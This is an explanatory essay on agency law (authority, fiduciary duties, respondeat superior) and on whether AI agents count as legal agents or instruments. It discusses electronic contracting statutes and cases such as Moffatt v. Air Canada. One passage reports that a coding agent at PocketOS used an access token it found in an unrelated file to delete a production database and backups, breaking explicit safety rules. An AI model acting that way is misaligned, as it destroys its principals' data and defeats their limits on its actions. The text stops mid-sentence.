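# The common law of agency as a framework for governing AI agents

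## What agency law says about authority, duties and liability

The common law of agency is the set of judge-made rules for cases in which one person acts for another. A manager who rents out an apartment for the building's owner is an agent, and the owner is the principal. The rules determine when the agent's acts bind the principal to outsiders (third parties), what the agent owes the principal, and who pays for harm the agent causes. Courts developed these rules for people and their organizations, and legal scholars now disagree about how they bear on AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Some would treat such a system as an agent in the law's sense, others would treat it as an instrument of whoever uses it, and a third group looks to agency law mainly for ideas on how to design and regulate AI. Because "agent" has a different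 meaning in computing, "legal agent" here means a person who has agreed to act on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control.

American lawyers usually look these rules up in a Restatement, which condenses the decisions of many courts into numbered rules with comments and illustrations. Restatements are published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. The current version, *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), replaced a second one from 1958. Deborah DeMott of Duke University was its Reporter, or lead drafter. Courts don't have to follow a Restatement, but this one is influential, partly because it lacks a rival. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* dates the last comprehensive American treatise to 1914, and adds that courts in the seven states with agency codes often reach the same results as courts that apply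 the common law. In a typical use recorded by the Institute, a federal appeals court cited § 5.03 for the rule that, in dealings with third parties, a principal is treated as knowing what its agent knows if the knowledge matters to the agent's duties.

### The elements of agency

Section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons. It arises when one person, the principal, shows a wish to have the other, the agent, act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. Each may be a human being or an organization, but Kleinberger (2011) notes in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* that neither may be a computer program.

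Parties can assent to an agency relationship without a written agreement or payment. Courts judge assent by how a reasonable person would have understood the parties' words and conduct, not by what anyone privately thought. Kleinberger gives the example of Henry II, who asked aloud whether nobody would rid him of Thomas Becket. Four barons took this as a request and killed the archbishop. On Kleinberger's reading, they acted as the king's agents, even if Henry did not mean for them to do it. Most courts will also treat a relationship as agency if it has all the elements, even if the contract says that neither side is the other's agent.

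An agent acts on the principal's behalf, which means the agent has agreed to put the principal's interests first in the matter at hand. A dry cleaner who cleans a student's suit benefits the student but does not act on the student's behalf, because each is only performing their half of a bargain.

A principal's control over an agent need not be close or continuous, but the principal must at least be able to set the goal, and has the power to give new instructions along the way. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, illustrates the point with *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, a federal appeals case from 2013. Priceline's customers named a price for a hotel room in a given area, and if Priceline could get a room for less, it kept the difference. The customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their agent and had made a secret profit. They lost because a customer who had placed a bid had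 no further say over how Priceline filled it or at what price. The court held that setting limits in advance is not the kind of control agency requires, and the nearly instantaneous transaction left no time to exercise any.

The last element is a fiduciary duty to act loyally for another's benefit rather than one's own. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court refused to treat the sponsors of a California ballot measure as agents of the state because they answered to nobody and owed the state's people no loyalty. Loyalty is also a consequence of agency. As DeMott explains in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine*, a claimant does not have to prove loyalty separately, because the law imposes the duty on anyone who occupies an agent's position. DeMott describes the agent as an extension of the principal. A trustee decides in a beneficiary's place, whereas an agent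 carries out the principal's own will, so an agent's actual authority ends when the agent learns that the principal has died.

### How an agent binds a principal

Under the Ninth Circuit's model federal jury instruction *4.8 Act of Agent is Act of Principal*, jurors treat anything an agent does within the scope of authority as the principal's own act. Lawyers call this attribution. The hard part is determining the scope of authority, which the law does in several ways.

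Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent actually and reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, given what the principal has conveyed. Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. H2O's *Agency* (2025), a chapter in an open-access casebook, gives the example of an agent told to drive a package across the country, who may buy gasoline at the principal's expense but may not sell a house.

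Section 2.02 also governs how an agent must read instructions, which are often unclear. If the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning controls. Otherwise the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the same position would, in light of the circumstances and the agent's fiduciary duty. Because of that duty, an agent may not exploit a gap or an ambiguity for its own benefit. Sometimes the only reasonable course is to ask. In one of Kleinberger's examples, a salesman at a hotel bar has a colleague's permission to charge a round of drinks to her room because it is happy hour. When he finds at the counter that happy hour is over, he has no authority to pay full price until he checks with her and she agrees. Later instructions override earlier ones, sometimes before the agent has read them. If a buyer lets his phone run down and misses a text message telling him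 to use a different ship, he has reason to know of the change and loses the authority to use the first ship.

Under § 2.03, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal and can trace that belief to the principal's own words or conduct. The agent's own claim to have authority is not enough. Kleinberger imagines a salesman with forged brochures who collects $100 for an insurance company that has never heard of him. The customer has no claim against the company, however convincing the brochures. Employers create apparent authority more often than they may realize, since putting someone behind a shop counter leads customers to believe that this person can make the promises counter clerks usually make. In *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, DeMott and Tan (2025) also mention the case of a principal that makes the agent its only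 point of contact with the third party.

The third party must also use ordinary caution before believing that the agent has authority. In *Truck Crane Service Co. v. Barr-Nelson*, a Minnesota case, a contractor's president wrote to a supplier denying a debt, and a vice president later signed a guarantee of the same debt. The court held that, because of the letter, the supplier should have asked whether the vice president could overrule the president.

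Estoppel, in § 2.05, can make people liable even if they never indicated that the supposed agent had authority to act for them. They must have either caused the third party's false belief in that authority, intentionally or carelessly, or known of it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must also have justifiably changed position to its detriment because of the belief. In Kleinberger's example, an antique dealer naps upstairs with the shop door unlocked while an impostor, posing as his wife, takes a $200 deposit from two newlyweds. The dealer probably owes the couple at least the $200.

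Ratification is a principal's acceptance of an act that was unauthorized when it was done. The law then treats the act as authorized from the start. The principal can accept by a statement or by conduct, such as knowingly keeping the benefits. The principal must know the material facts, accept the whole transaction, and do so before the third party withdraws. Ratification generally frees the agent from liability to the principal for exceeding its authority, unless the principal ratified only to cut its losses.

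### What the agent owes the principal

Suppose a firm employs a buyer to purchase its vans. Under § 8.01, the buyer must act loyally for the firm's benefit in everything connected with that work. The next four sections set out what this duty forbids. The buyer may not accept a commission from a van dealer (§ 8.02) or sell the firm one of the buyer's own vans (§ 8.03). While employed, the buyer may not compete with the firm or help its competitors, but may quietly prepare to start a business later (§ 8.04). The buyer also may not use the firm's property or confidential information for private purposes (§ 8.05).

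The firm can consent to any of this, but § 8.06 sets strict conditions. The buyer must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every material fact that the buyer knows or should know, unless the firm already knows it or does not wish to know it. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that the firm could expect in the ordinary course, so a blanket waiver is ineffective. DeMott compares the standard to a victim's consent to an intentional tort, which requires that the victim actually be willing for the particular conduct to occur.

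Contracts can still narrow the duty of loyalty, and this leaves the principal less protected than § 8.06 suggests. In *Reale v. Sotheby's*, a collector consigned coins for auction and, by his account, told the auction house to keep an expert he loathed away from the sale. The auction house consulted the expert anyway. It won because the consignment agreement gave it complete discretion over experts. It therefore had no duty to obey the collector on that point or to tell him it had consulted the expert.

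Other duties concern performance. An agent must work with the care, competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show (§ 8.08). An agent must act only within actual authority and obey the principal's lawful instructions, but has no duty to obey an order to break the law (§ 8.09). An agent must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent has reason to know the principal would want (§ 8.11).

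### A van for $23,000

The rules on authority and the rules on duty can give different answers about the same purchase. Suppose a firm tells a seller that its buyer purchases vans on the firm's behalf, but privately tells the buyer to pay no more than $20,000 for any van. The buyer then agrees to pay the seller $23,000 for a van worth $20,000.

The buyer had no actual authority to agree to $23,000, because nobody who knows of the cap can reasonably believe that the firm wants to pay more. But the buyer did have apparent authority, because the firm itself told the seller that this person buys its vans, buying normally includes agreeing on a price, and nothing alerted the seller to a limit. A price 15 percent above value is high, but not so strange that the seller had to check with the firm first, as a price of $60,000 might have been. The contract therefore binds the firm, which must take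 the van and pay $23,000.

Kleinberger gives two reasons for putting the risk on the firm. Although the firm and the seller are both more or less blameless, the firm could have prevented the misunderstanding. Trade would also slow down if every seller had to check that each buyer really had the powers they appeared to have. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* argues more broadly that a principal who chooses to act through an agent should not escape the consequences of that choice.

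Between the firm and its buyer the result is different. Kleinberger separates the power to bind a principal from the right to do so, and the buyer had only the power. Exceeding the cap breached § 8.09, and the firm can recover its loss:

$23,000 paid − $20,000 in value received = $3,000.

The loss depends on the van's value as well as the cap. If the van had been worth $23,000, the buyer would still have broken the instruction, but the firm would have had little to claim. Hong Kong's real estate regulator, the Estate Agents Authority, describes a parallel case under the common law there. Its *Unauthorised acts of agents* says that an agent who accepts less than the seller's specified price is liable to the seller for the resulting loss. Even with a right to $3,000, the firm can recover only what the buyer can pay. The firm should also be careful about approving the deal afterward, since a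 free and informed ratification could release the buyer from liability. Just paying a price it already owes should not have that effect.

Now suppose the seller knew of the $20,000 cap. The seller could not reasonably believe that the buyer had authority to agree to $23,000, so there is no apparent authority. Estoppel also fails because the seller's reliance was not justified. Unless the firm ratifies the deal, it owes the seller nothing and has no $3,000 loss to recover from the buyer.

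The seller who knew of the cap cannot enforce the contract today, but that outcome was once less certain. The Second Restatement recognized "inherent agency power", a catch-all that could bind a principal without actual or apparent authority. The Third Restatement dropped it. DeMott argues that the doctrine risked holding principals to deals with third parties who had notice that the agent lacked authority. Kleinberger reads it more narrowly, as already excluding third parties who knew the agent lacked authority.

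Under § 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. The subagent is then an agent of both the appointing agent and the original principal, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. But employees whom a manager hires on a company's behalf are agents of the company, not of the manager. The manager must choose and supervise them with care but does not guarantee their work.

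### Who pays for harm

A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving or fraud, for which the victim can claim damages. An agent is always liable for its own torts (§ 7.01), and acting on orders is no defense by itself. In some cases the victim can also claim damages from the principal, who is likely to have more money.

H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025) sets out the main grounds for holding a principal liable in tort. A principal is liable for tortious conduct that it authorized or later ratified (§ 7.04), as when someone hires an agent to start a fight. A principal is also liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising the agent (§ 7.05). The casebook's example is an employer who knows that its pizza delivery driver drives blindfolded. If a principal gives an agent apparent authority to sell a bicycle, and the agent lies to the customer about what the bicycle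 is made of, the principal is liable for the fraud (§ 7.08).

Respondeat superior (§ 7.07) goes further, making an employer liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of employment even if the employer was not at fault. This is vicarious liability, or liability for someone else's wrong. An employee is within that scope while doing assigned work or engaging in conduct subject to the employer's control, but not while pursuing an independent course that isn't meant to serve the employer at all. In Kleinberger's example, a car rental company hires a shuttle driver with a clean record and good references, who then drives drunk and crashes. The company is liable even though the manager who hired him did nothing wrong.

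Much therefore depends on who counts as an employee. The Restatement counts an agent as an employee if the principal directs how the agent does the work, or is entitled to direct it. Those who fall outside this definition are usually called "independent contractors", a term that covers two groups. Some, like the dry cleaner, are not agents at all. Others, like an outside broker who sells a client's land, are agents who take instructions about the goal but decide for themselves how to reach it. If the broker runs someone over on the way to a viewing, the client is not ordinarily liable unless the client authorized the wrongful conduct or was careless in choosing the broker.

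Under a wider rule in the Second Restatement, a principal could be liable merely because the agency relationship had helped the agent commit the tort. The Third Restatement rejects this rule. DeMott, who drafted the rejection, still thinks a court may be justified in going beyond the grounds for liability it lists when a principal has given an agent power over a vulnerable person's life. She cites a 2009 decision against an assisted-living home.

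## Whether an AI system is a legal agent or an instrument

Suppose the firm from the van example replaces its buyer with an AI agent, with the same orders to pay no more than $20,000, and the system commits the firm to paying $60,000. If the law treats the system as an instrument, like a telephone or an order form, the purchase is the firm's own act, and the firm cannot use its private cap as a defense against the seller. If the system is a legal agent, the firm can argue that it never authorized that price, and that a seller offered three times a van's value should have checked. The classification also affects who pays when an AI agent injures someone, and which facts the law assumes its user knows.

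### The argument for legal agency

Samir Chopra of Brooklyn College and Laurence White, then at Britain's Financial Services Authority, made an early case for treating programs as legal agents. Their *Artificial Agents* starts from a problem in contract law. A contract needs two parties who agree on its terms and intend to create legal obligations. A program is not a legal person, so the parties must be the people for whom the programs run, whom Chopra and White call operators. But an operator whose program settles a price overnight may not know the deal's terms, or even that the deal exists.

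Most legislative proposals of the time solved this by treating programs as tools, so whatever a program did, intended or not, counted as the operator's act. Chopra and White point out that this is stricter than the rule for human agents, whose principals can object that the agent lacked authority. They thought this harshness was not yet obvious because existing programs had little autonomy. Once programs choose terms that nobody reviews, it may be unfair and inefficient to make operators bear every loss from erratic behavior.

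Chopra and White think an autonomous program can behave like a good employee, who makes many decisions the employer never hears about but stays within familiar limits. They see little difficulty in holding operators to decisions of that kind. Cases are harder when a program does something its operator could not have expected, and the outcome then depends on which legal theory the court adopts. Besides the tool theory, a court could say that the operator has made a standing offer to the public, as the owner of a vending machine does. It could also apply the "objective" theory of contract, under which agreement depends on what the other party could reasonably believe. Or it could treat the program as a legal agent, with or without making it a legal person.

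| Theory | Does an erratic contract bind the operator? | Who else might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mere tool | Yes | The program's designer, if the operator has a claim against it |
| Standing offer or objective theory | Not if the other party could not reasonably believe the operator would agree | Usually nobody, so the other party bears the loss |
| Legal agent, not a person | Not if the contract is outside actual and apparent authority | Possibly the designer, under product liability law |
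| Legal agent and legal person | Not if the contract is outside actual and apparent authority | The program itself, for exceeding its authority |

Under the legal-agency theory, a program's authority covers the contracts it has both the permission and the means to make, so a firm can limit its exposure in advance to some extent. But a court can often reach the same result without this theory. If no reasonable seller would believe that the firm meant to pay $60,000 for a $20,000 van, the objective theory already protects the firm, and Chopra and White acknowledge that courts could add a reasonableness requirement to the tool theory too. Legal agency also offers a developed body of rules on limits, ratification and notice, which courts might otherwise have to rebuild piece by piece.

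### The argument that AI systems are instruments

The Restatement's definition of a person excludes computer programs. Under § 1.04, only a person can be a principal or an agent, and a person is an individual, a government body, or an organization or other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. As Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, comment e to that section groups computer programs with animals and inanimate objects, and classes programs, "at present", as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The accompanying notes cite a robbery case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon, and another case that describes dogs as non-persons that cannot be sued.

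Powell thinks the words "at present" leave room for change. The notes rely on an article from 2000 that describes a programmed machine as merely responding to its programming. Powell thinks this description fits automated systems, which follow set routines in predictable surroundings, but not autonomous systems, which adapt to events nobody planned for. AI agents are plainly autonomous in that sense. But lack of volition was only one of the article's reasons. Another was that a machine owes no duties and cannot be a defendant, and better technology does not by itself change either fact.

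*When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (DeMott, 2026) describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" (quoted in Mik, 2026, *A Warning on Agentic AI*), and the legal agent of neither. This holds however independently the system operates, because it is still not a person and cannot be held liable for losses it causes. DeMott also warns against borrowing selected parts of agency law by analogy, because the meaning of its terms depends on the detailed rules around them. She leaves some room for apparent authority when a company presents a tool to the public as its representative.

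The instrument view is attractive in practice because it keeps responsibility with people and companies that a court can reach, and they cannot defeat a lawsuit just by blaming the software.

### Personhood, consent and assets

Lack of personhood is the most obvious obstacle to legal agency, but legislatures could remove it. Chopra and White note that English admiralty law lets people sue a ship, and that other legal systems have recognized temples and idols as persons. They also argue that agency doesn't require personhood, because Roman slaves were not legal persons but could make contracts for their masters. This example shows that a legal system can give a non-person this power, but not that American common law does. Roman slaves were also human beings who could understand the contracts they made.

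Mik, who sides with DeMott on status, says that legal personhood comes from a legislator's decision, not from computing power. Chopra and White also expect lawmakers to settle the matter on practical grounds, but the two camps disagree about whether granting software that status would do any good. Chopra and White did not think the contract puzzle alone justified personhood, but they argue for it in their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Lawmakers who agreed would first have to decide what counts as one AI system. Several copies of a program working together could be one person or many, and a public register of programs might cost more than it was worth.

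The law professor Shawn Bayern has suggested a way for an AI-run entity to become a legal agent without new legislation. As Powell describes it, someone sets up a limited liability company with no human members and puts an AI system in control. The company is a legal person and could therefore be an agent, although a state could prevent this by amending its company law. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to the modern corporation, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. A company run only by software would be a legal person with no such officeholder.

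Courts judge assent from conduct, so consent is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, notes that under § 1.01 an agent can assent by performing the requested service, without telling the principal. An AI agent that starts on a task outwardly fits that description. But an agent also takes on duties by assenting, and it is hard to see what duties an AI system takes on if nobody can enforce them against it. An agent must also be of sound mind, in the sense of understanding the nature of the act. Chopra and White concede that this is a difficulty, and they thought the law would have to adapt the rule for programs without humanlike intelligence.

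The lack of assets matters more, because an AI agent cannot pay the damages that a human agent would owe to the principal or to an injured pedestrian. Chopra and White reply that people seldom rely on their right to sue an agent for exceeding its authority, so they would not lose much. That is a fair point about compensation, since many human agents could not pay a large judgment either. But the prospect of having to pay also restrains human agents, and there is no reason to expect it to restrain software that has no assets. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts more generally that conventional incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents.

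Unpredictability, however, is a poor reason to keep AI systems out of agency law. Human agents use discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions, and much of agency law exists to deal with the results. Comment c to § 1.01, which Chang quotes, even allows for agents whose professional judgment the principal has no right to control. The law of tools has no equivalent of the buyer who had the power to pay $23,000 but no right to do so, because a tool has no authority to exceed.

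Some scholars would not classify every AI system the same way. *Acting with AI* (2026) divides harms according to how the person and the system interacted. If the person used the system only as a tool, ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. If the person and the system planned the work together, the paper applies the control test for independent contractors. It treats "autonomous drift" as a separate type. This division fits the range of present uses better than a single label, but a long task can begin as tool use and end as drift, and a court would have to decide when the change occurred.

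### What the user would be presumed to know

Legal agency would also burden the principals it seems to protect. The law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. If an AI system were a legal agent, a company that used it to read customer emails would be treated as knowing about a safety complaint in one of them, even if no employee had seen it. Supporters of legal agency can argue that this is an advantage, because a company should not be better off for having software rather than a clerk read the complaint.

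DeMott accepts that the rule could simplify litigation over opaque AI systems, but lists it among the problems legal agency would bring. Mik warns that developers and deployers might have to answer for all the material information their systems processed, or perhaps could have inferred. Mik also doubts that a rule made for human memory can work for information in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because that information is so difficult to extract.

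The rule's limits ease some of these worries. It covers only facts that matter to the agent's duties, which would exclude most of what a model absorbed in training. An email the system has just read is also easy to find in the company's records. The harder case is a system that had all the facts needed to infer a danger but left no record of whether it did.

### Harm to third parties

People injured by AI systems might benefit most from respondeat superior. The car rental company whose shuttle driver crashed drunk had to pay even though its manager had hired him carefully. Suppose the company replaces the driver with an AI system, which it also chooses carefully, and the shuttle hits a pedestrian. If the system is an instrument, the pedestrian must generally prove that the company was careless or that the manufacturer sold a defective product. If the law treats the system like an employee,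 the company pays for careless driving on company business. It seems odd that the pedestrian's claim would be weaker because the company replaced a person with a machine.

A court would have to modify the analogy between an AI system and an employee before using it. Respondeat superior requires a tort by the employee, and software cannot commit one because it owes nobody a duty of care. The court would instead have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. That comparison is manageable for driving, but less so for work that no person has ever done at the same speed or scale.

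The rules on scope of employment are easier to apply to AI agents. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules but stayed within the access it had. An employee who did the same would probably still have been acting within the scope of employment, despite breaking the rules, because they were trying to do the assigned job.

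The Restatement's control test for employees poses a bigger problem. A company that lets an AI agent choose its own methods could argue that the system resembles an outside broker rather than an employee. If that argument succeeded, the company could reduce its liability by giving its systems more autonomy.

The test concerns the right to control, whether or not anyone uses it. Chang quotes comment f to § 7.07, under which all employers retain that right, "however infrequently exercised". A company that can halt, reconfigure or override its AI agent therefore keeps considerable control even if it rarely steps in. But some courts require more control before they call an agent an employee. Chang cites a 2020 decision by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which contrasted the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with a far more intrusive right of control over employees. A business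 that rents an AI agent from a developer might well fall short of this stricter test, because it can set the task and switch the system off but usually cannot inspect or rewrite the model.

Under a strict employer-style rule, greater autonomy would not reduce a deployer's liability. Lawmakers could make deployers liable whenever their AI agents cause harm through conduct that would be wrongful in a person, regardless of how much control the deployer had. This would be new law, because it abandons the distinction between employees and independent contractors. It would also need a broad definition of the assigned task. If deployers could argue that a system had set off on an independent course, as employers can with a human employee, greater autonomy would again reduce their liability.

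The instrument view has a similar weakness. Treating an AI agent as a tool gives the victim someone to sue, but the victim may still lose when liability depends on carelessness. The company can argue that it could not have foreseen what its system would do, and this argument becomes more plausible as the system becomes less predictable.

### What lawmakers, courts and regulators have done

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) established this rule in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts reports that it took effect on January 1, 2026. Defendants can still offer evidence on causation and foreseeability. The shuttle company, for example, could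 not tell a Californian court that the AI was to blame, but it could still argue that it had chosen a well-tested system and had no reason to expect a crash. The pedestrian would still need a legal ground for holding the company liable.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is the company that sells the software, not the software itself. As Chang recounts, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform. Every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal employment discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and Mobley argues that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday.

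In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue claims of disparate impact, that is, that the screening fell more heavily on protected groups. She reasoned that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A company that merely sold an employer a spreadsheet would not be the employer's agent, even if the employer used it to filter out older applicants. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age discrimination. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The law firm FMG Law reports that a June 2026 ruling also allowed disability claims based on possible proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment. The court has not yet decided whether Workday was the employers'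 agent or whether its software discriminated. Chang expects summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, within the next few years.

Workday is a corporation with assets and customer contracts, so the objections about personhood, consent and money do not apply to it. Control is harder to establish, because employers cannot inspect the proprietary rules the software uses to screen applicants. Chang argues that employers still have enough control because they can end the contract, disable features and override individual results. Chang also cites California regulations from October 2025 that define an employer's agent as "any person" acting on the employer's behalf, including through an automated decision system. Both the lawsuit and the regulations are compatible with DeMott's view, since a company can be a legal agent while its software remains an instrument.

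Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also describes AI agents as tools. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, by Zweifel-Keegan, reports that he told a Reuters event on September 25, 2026 that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Brinsa, Ferguson added that audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems doing what people had told them to. Brinsa notes that these remarks are not law. They also fit the PocketOS incident poorly, because that coding agent did what its instructions forbade.

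Treating AI agents as tools can also leave gaps where the law requires intent. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, who agreed that AI agents do not act independently of their creators. But Ohm pointed out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law, applies only if a person gains access intentionally. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and nobody meant it to, the company running the agent may not have violated that law.

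## Who is bound when an AI agent buys or makes a promise

American contract law has treated software as a tool for 25 years. When a program places an order, electronic contracting statutes let the order count as the act of the person using the program, and nobody has to show that the program had authority. The statutes are much less helpful when a program agrees to something its user never wanted.

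### Contracts formed by machines

The main state statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. It applies between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Despite the name, it is not a legal agent. The official comment calls it a tool and makes whoever uses it generally responsible for the results, since a tool has no will of its own. The drafters had in mind systems like a carmaker's computer that sends orders to a supplier's computer under preset rules. They also foresaw programs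 that could "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts room to interpret the definition accordingly. The definition easily covers an AI agent that shops for its user, though the comment's description of a tool confined to its programming fits such an agent less well.

Under § 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or what terms they reached. A person can also form a contract with a machine, for example by clicking a button that they know will complete a sale. According to the comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. An operator who was asleep when the program settled the price therefore still counts as having intended to contract, which resolves the puzzle that Chopra and White started from. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and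 according to the comment, a person's acts include those of their human and electronic agents.

Section 10 covers errors, but it mostly protects people dealing with someone else's automated system. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's automated ordering page, and the page offers no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer can cancel by promptly notifying the seller, following reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not using them. If the page had shown a confirmation screen, the customer would have to rely on other law.

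A user whose own AI agent orders 1,000 instead of 100 does not have this right to cancel, because the comment treats the mistake as a system error. If the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error, and only one of them followed it, that party can cancel. Otherwise the result depends on their contract and the ordinary law of mistake, where it often matters whether the other side had reason to know about the error.

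The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 leaves even more to other law. Under 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h) (2004), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not specify when an action is attributable. Section 7001(b) preserves most other rules on the parties' rights and obligations, so a court must turn to state contract law, UETA or possibly agency law. The Act's definition of an electronic agent requires only that nobody review the action when it happens, so a user who sets a spending cap beforehand and reads the receipts afterward is still using one.

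### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Model laws have no force until a country enacts them. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality, but adds that the rules on attribution are not meant to displace agency law.

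Under article 7, the contracting parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. That person cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected. The guide suggests considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These questions are harder to answer than they were in the 1990s because a business may now rent a system that another company designed and operates.

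Article 8 offers some relief, but countries can leave it out. It stops the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions are met:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The rule covers programming errors, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but produce surprising results. The parties can agree on a different rule. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

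The drafters also considered a rule for deciding what the user of an automated system knew or intended, but left the question to judges. They did not address any claims the user might have against the company that supplies the system.

### False promises to customers

AI systems also talk to customers and sometimes give them false information. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares the same day. It answered that travelers who had already flown could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with a rule excluding requests made after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

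Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting, in his own much-quoted words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission". At least under the Restatement, the argument would be weak even if a human employee had given the information, because a principal is liable for misstatements that its agent makes with apparent authority.

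Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and applied the tort of negligent misrepresentation, so he did not need agency law. The tort requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, and Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline could not explain why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. Moffatt would not have taken the last-minute flight at full price.

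The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. It made two addition errors that reduced the award by C$20.

The decision carries little weight as a precedent because the tribunal's rulings do not bind the courts. Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online body for certain claims of up to C$5,000. Air Canada also defended the case poorly. It offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A company that could show that it had tested its chatbot carefully might defeat a negligence claim over the same false answer.

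DeMott suggests that a company could be liable under apparent authority when it holds an AI tool out to the public. The company's own conduct would lead customers to believe the tool could speak for it, and they would not have to prove the company was careless. Mik replies that customers may see only one entity, the company. Apparent authority normally involves a belief that one person may act for another, and someone typing into an airline's help window may have no such belief.

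Mik's objection fits *Moffatt* well, but the customer still has a remedy. If the customer sees only the airline, the statement is the airline's own, and a court can ask whether a reasonable person would have taken it as a promise. DeMott's approach seems more useful when a tool visibly represents someone else, such as a marketplace assistant that negotiates for independent sellers. Customers would then see the assistant and the seller as separate, and might reasonably wonder what the assistant may promise on the seller's behalf.

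### The van for $23,000, bought by an AI agent

Suppose the firm tells a seller that an AI agent buys its vans. The AI agent has the same private cap of $20,000, but it agrees to pay $23,000 for a van worth $20,000.

If the AI agent is an instrument, the purchase is the firm's own, and § 14 bars the firm from objecting that no employee saw the price. If it is a legal agent, as Chopra and White propose, it had apparent but not actual authority, like the human buyer. Under article 8, the firm might show that it could not reasonably have expected the purchase, but it could not show that the seller should have known this. Under all three approaches, the firm must take the van and pay $23,000.

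The firm could then recover its $3,000 loss from a human agent, but it has no such claim against an AI agent, which cannot owe anything unless the law makes it a legal person with its own assets.

The firm could turn to the developer instead, but the developer's duty depends mainly on its contract with the firm and is not automatically the same as the human buyer's. If the developer promised that the system would respect spending caps, the firm may recover the $3,000, unless the contract excludes or limits such claims. Without that promise, the firm would have to sue for negligence or product liability, and many American courts restrict those claims when the only loss is financial. A firm that bought the system from a separate deployer would first have to work out which company promised what.

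Other facts would change the result between the firm and the seller:

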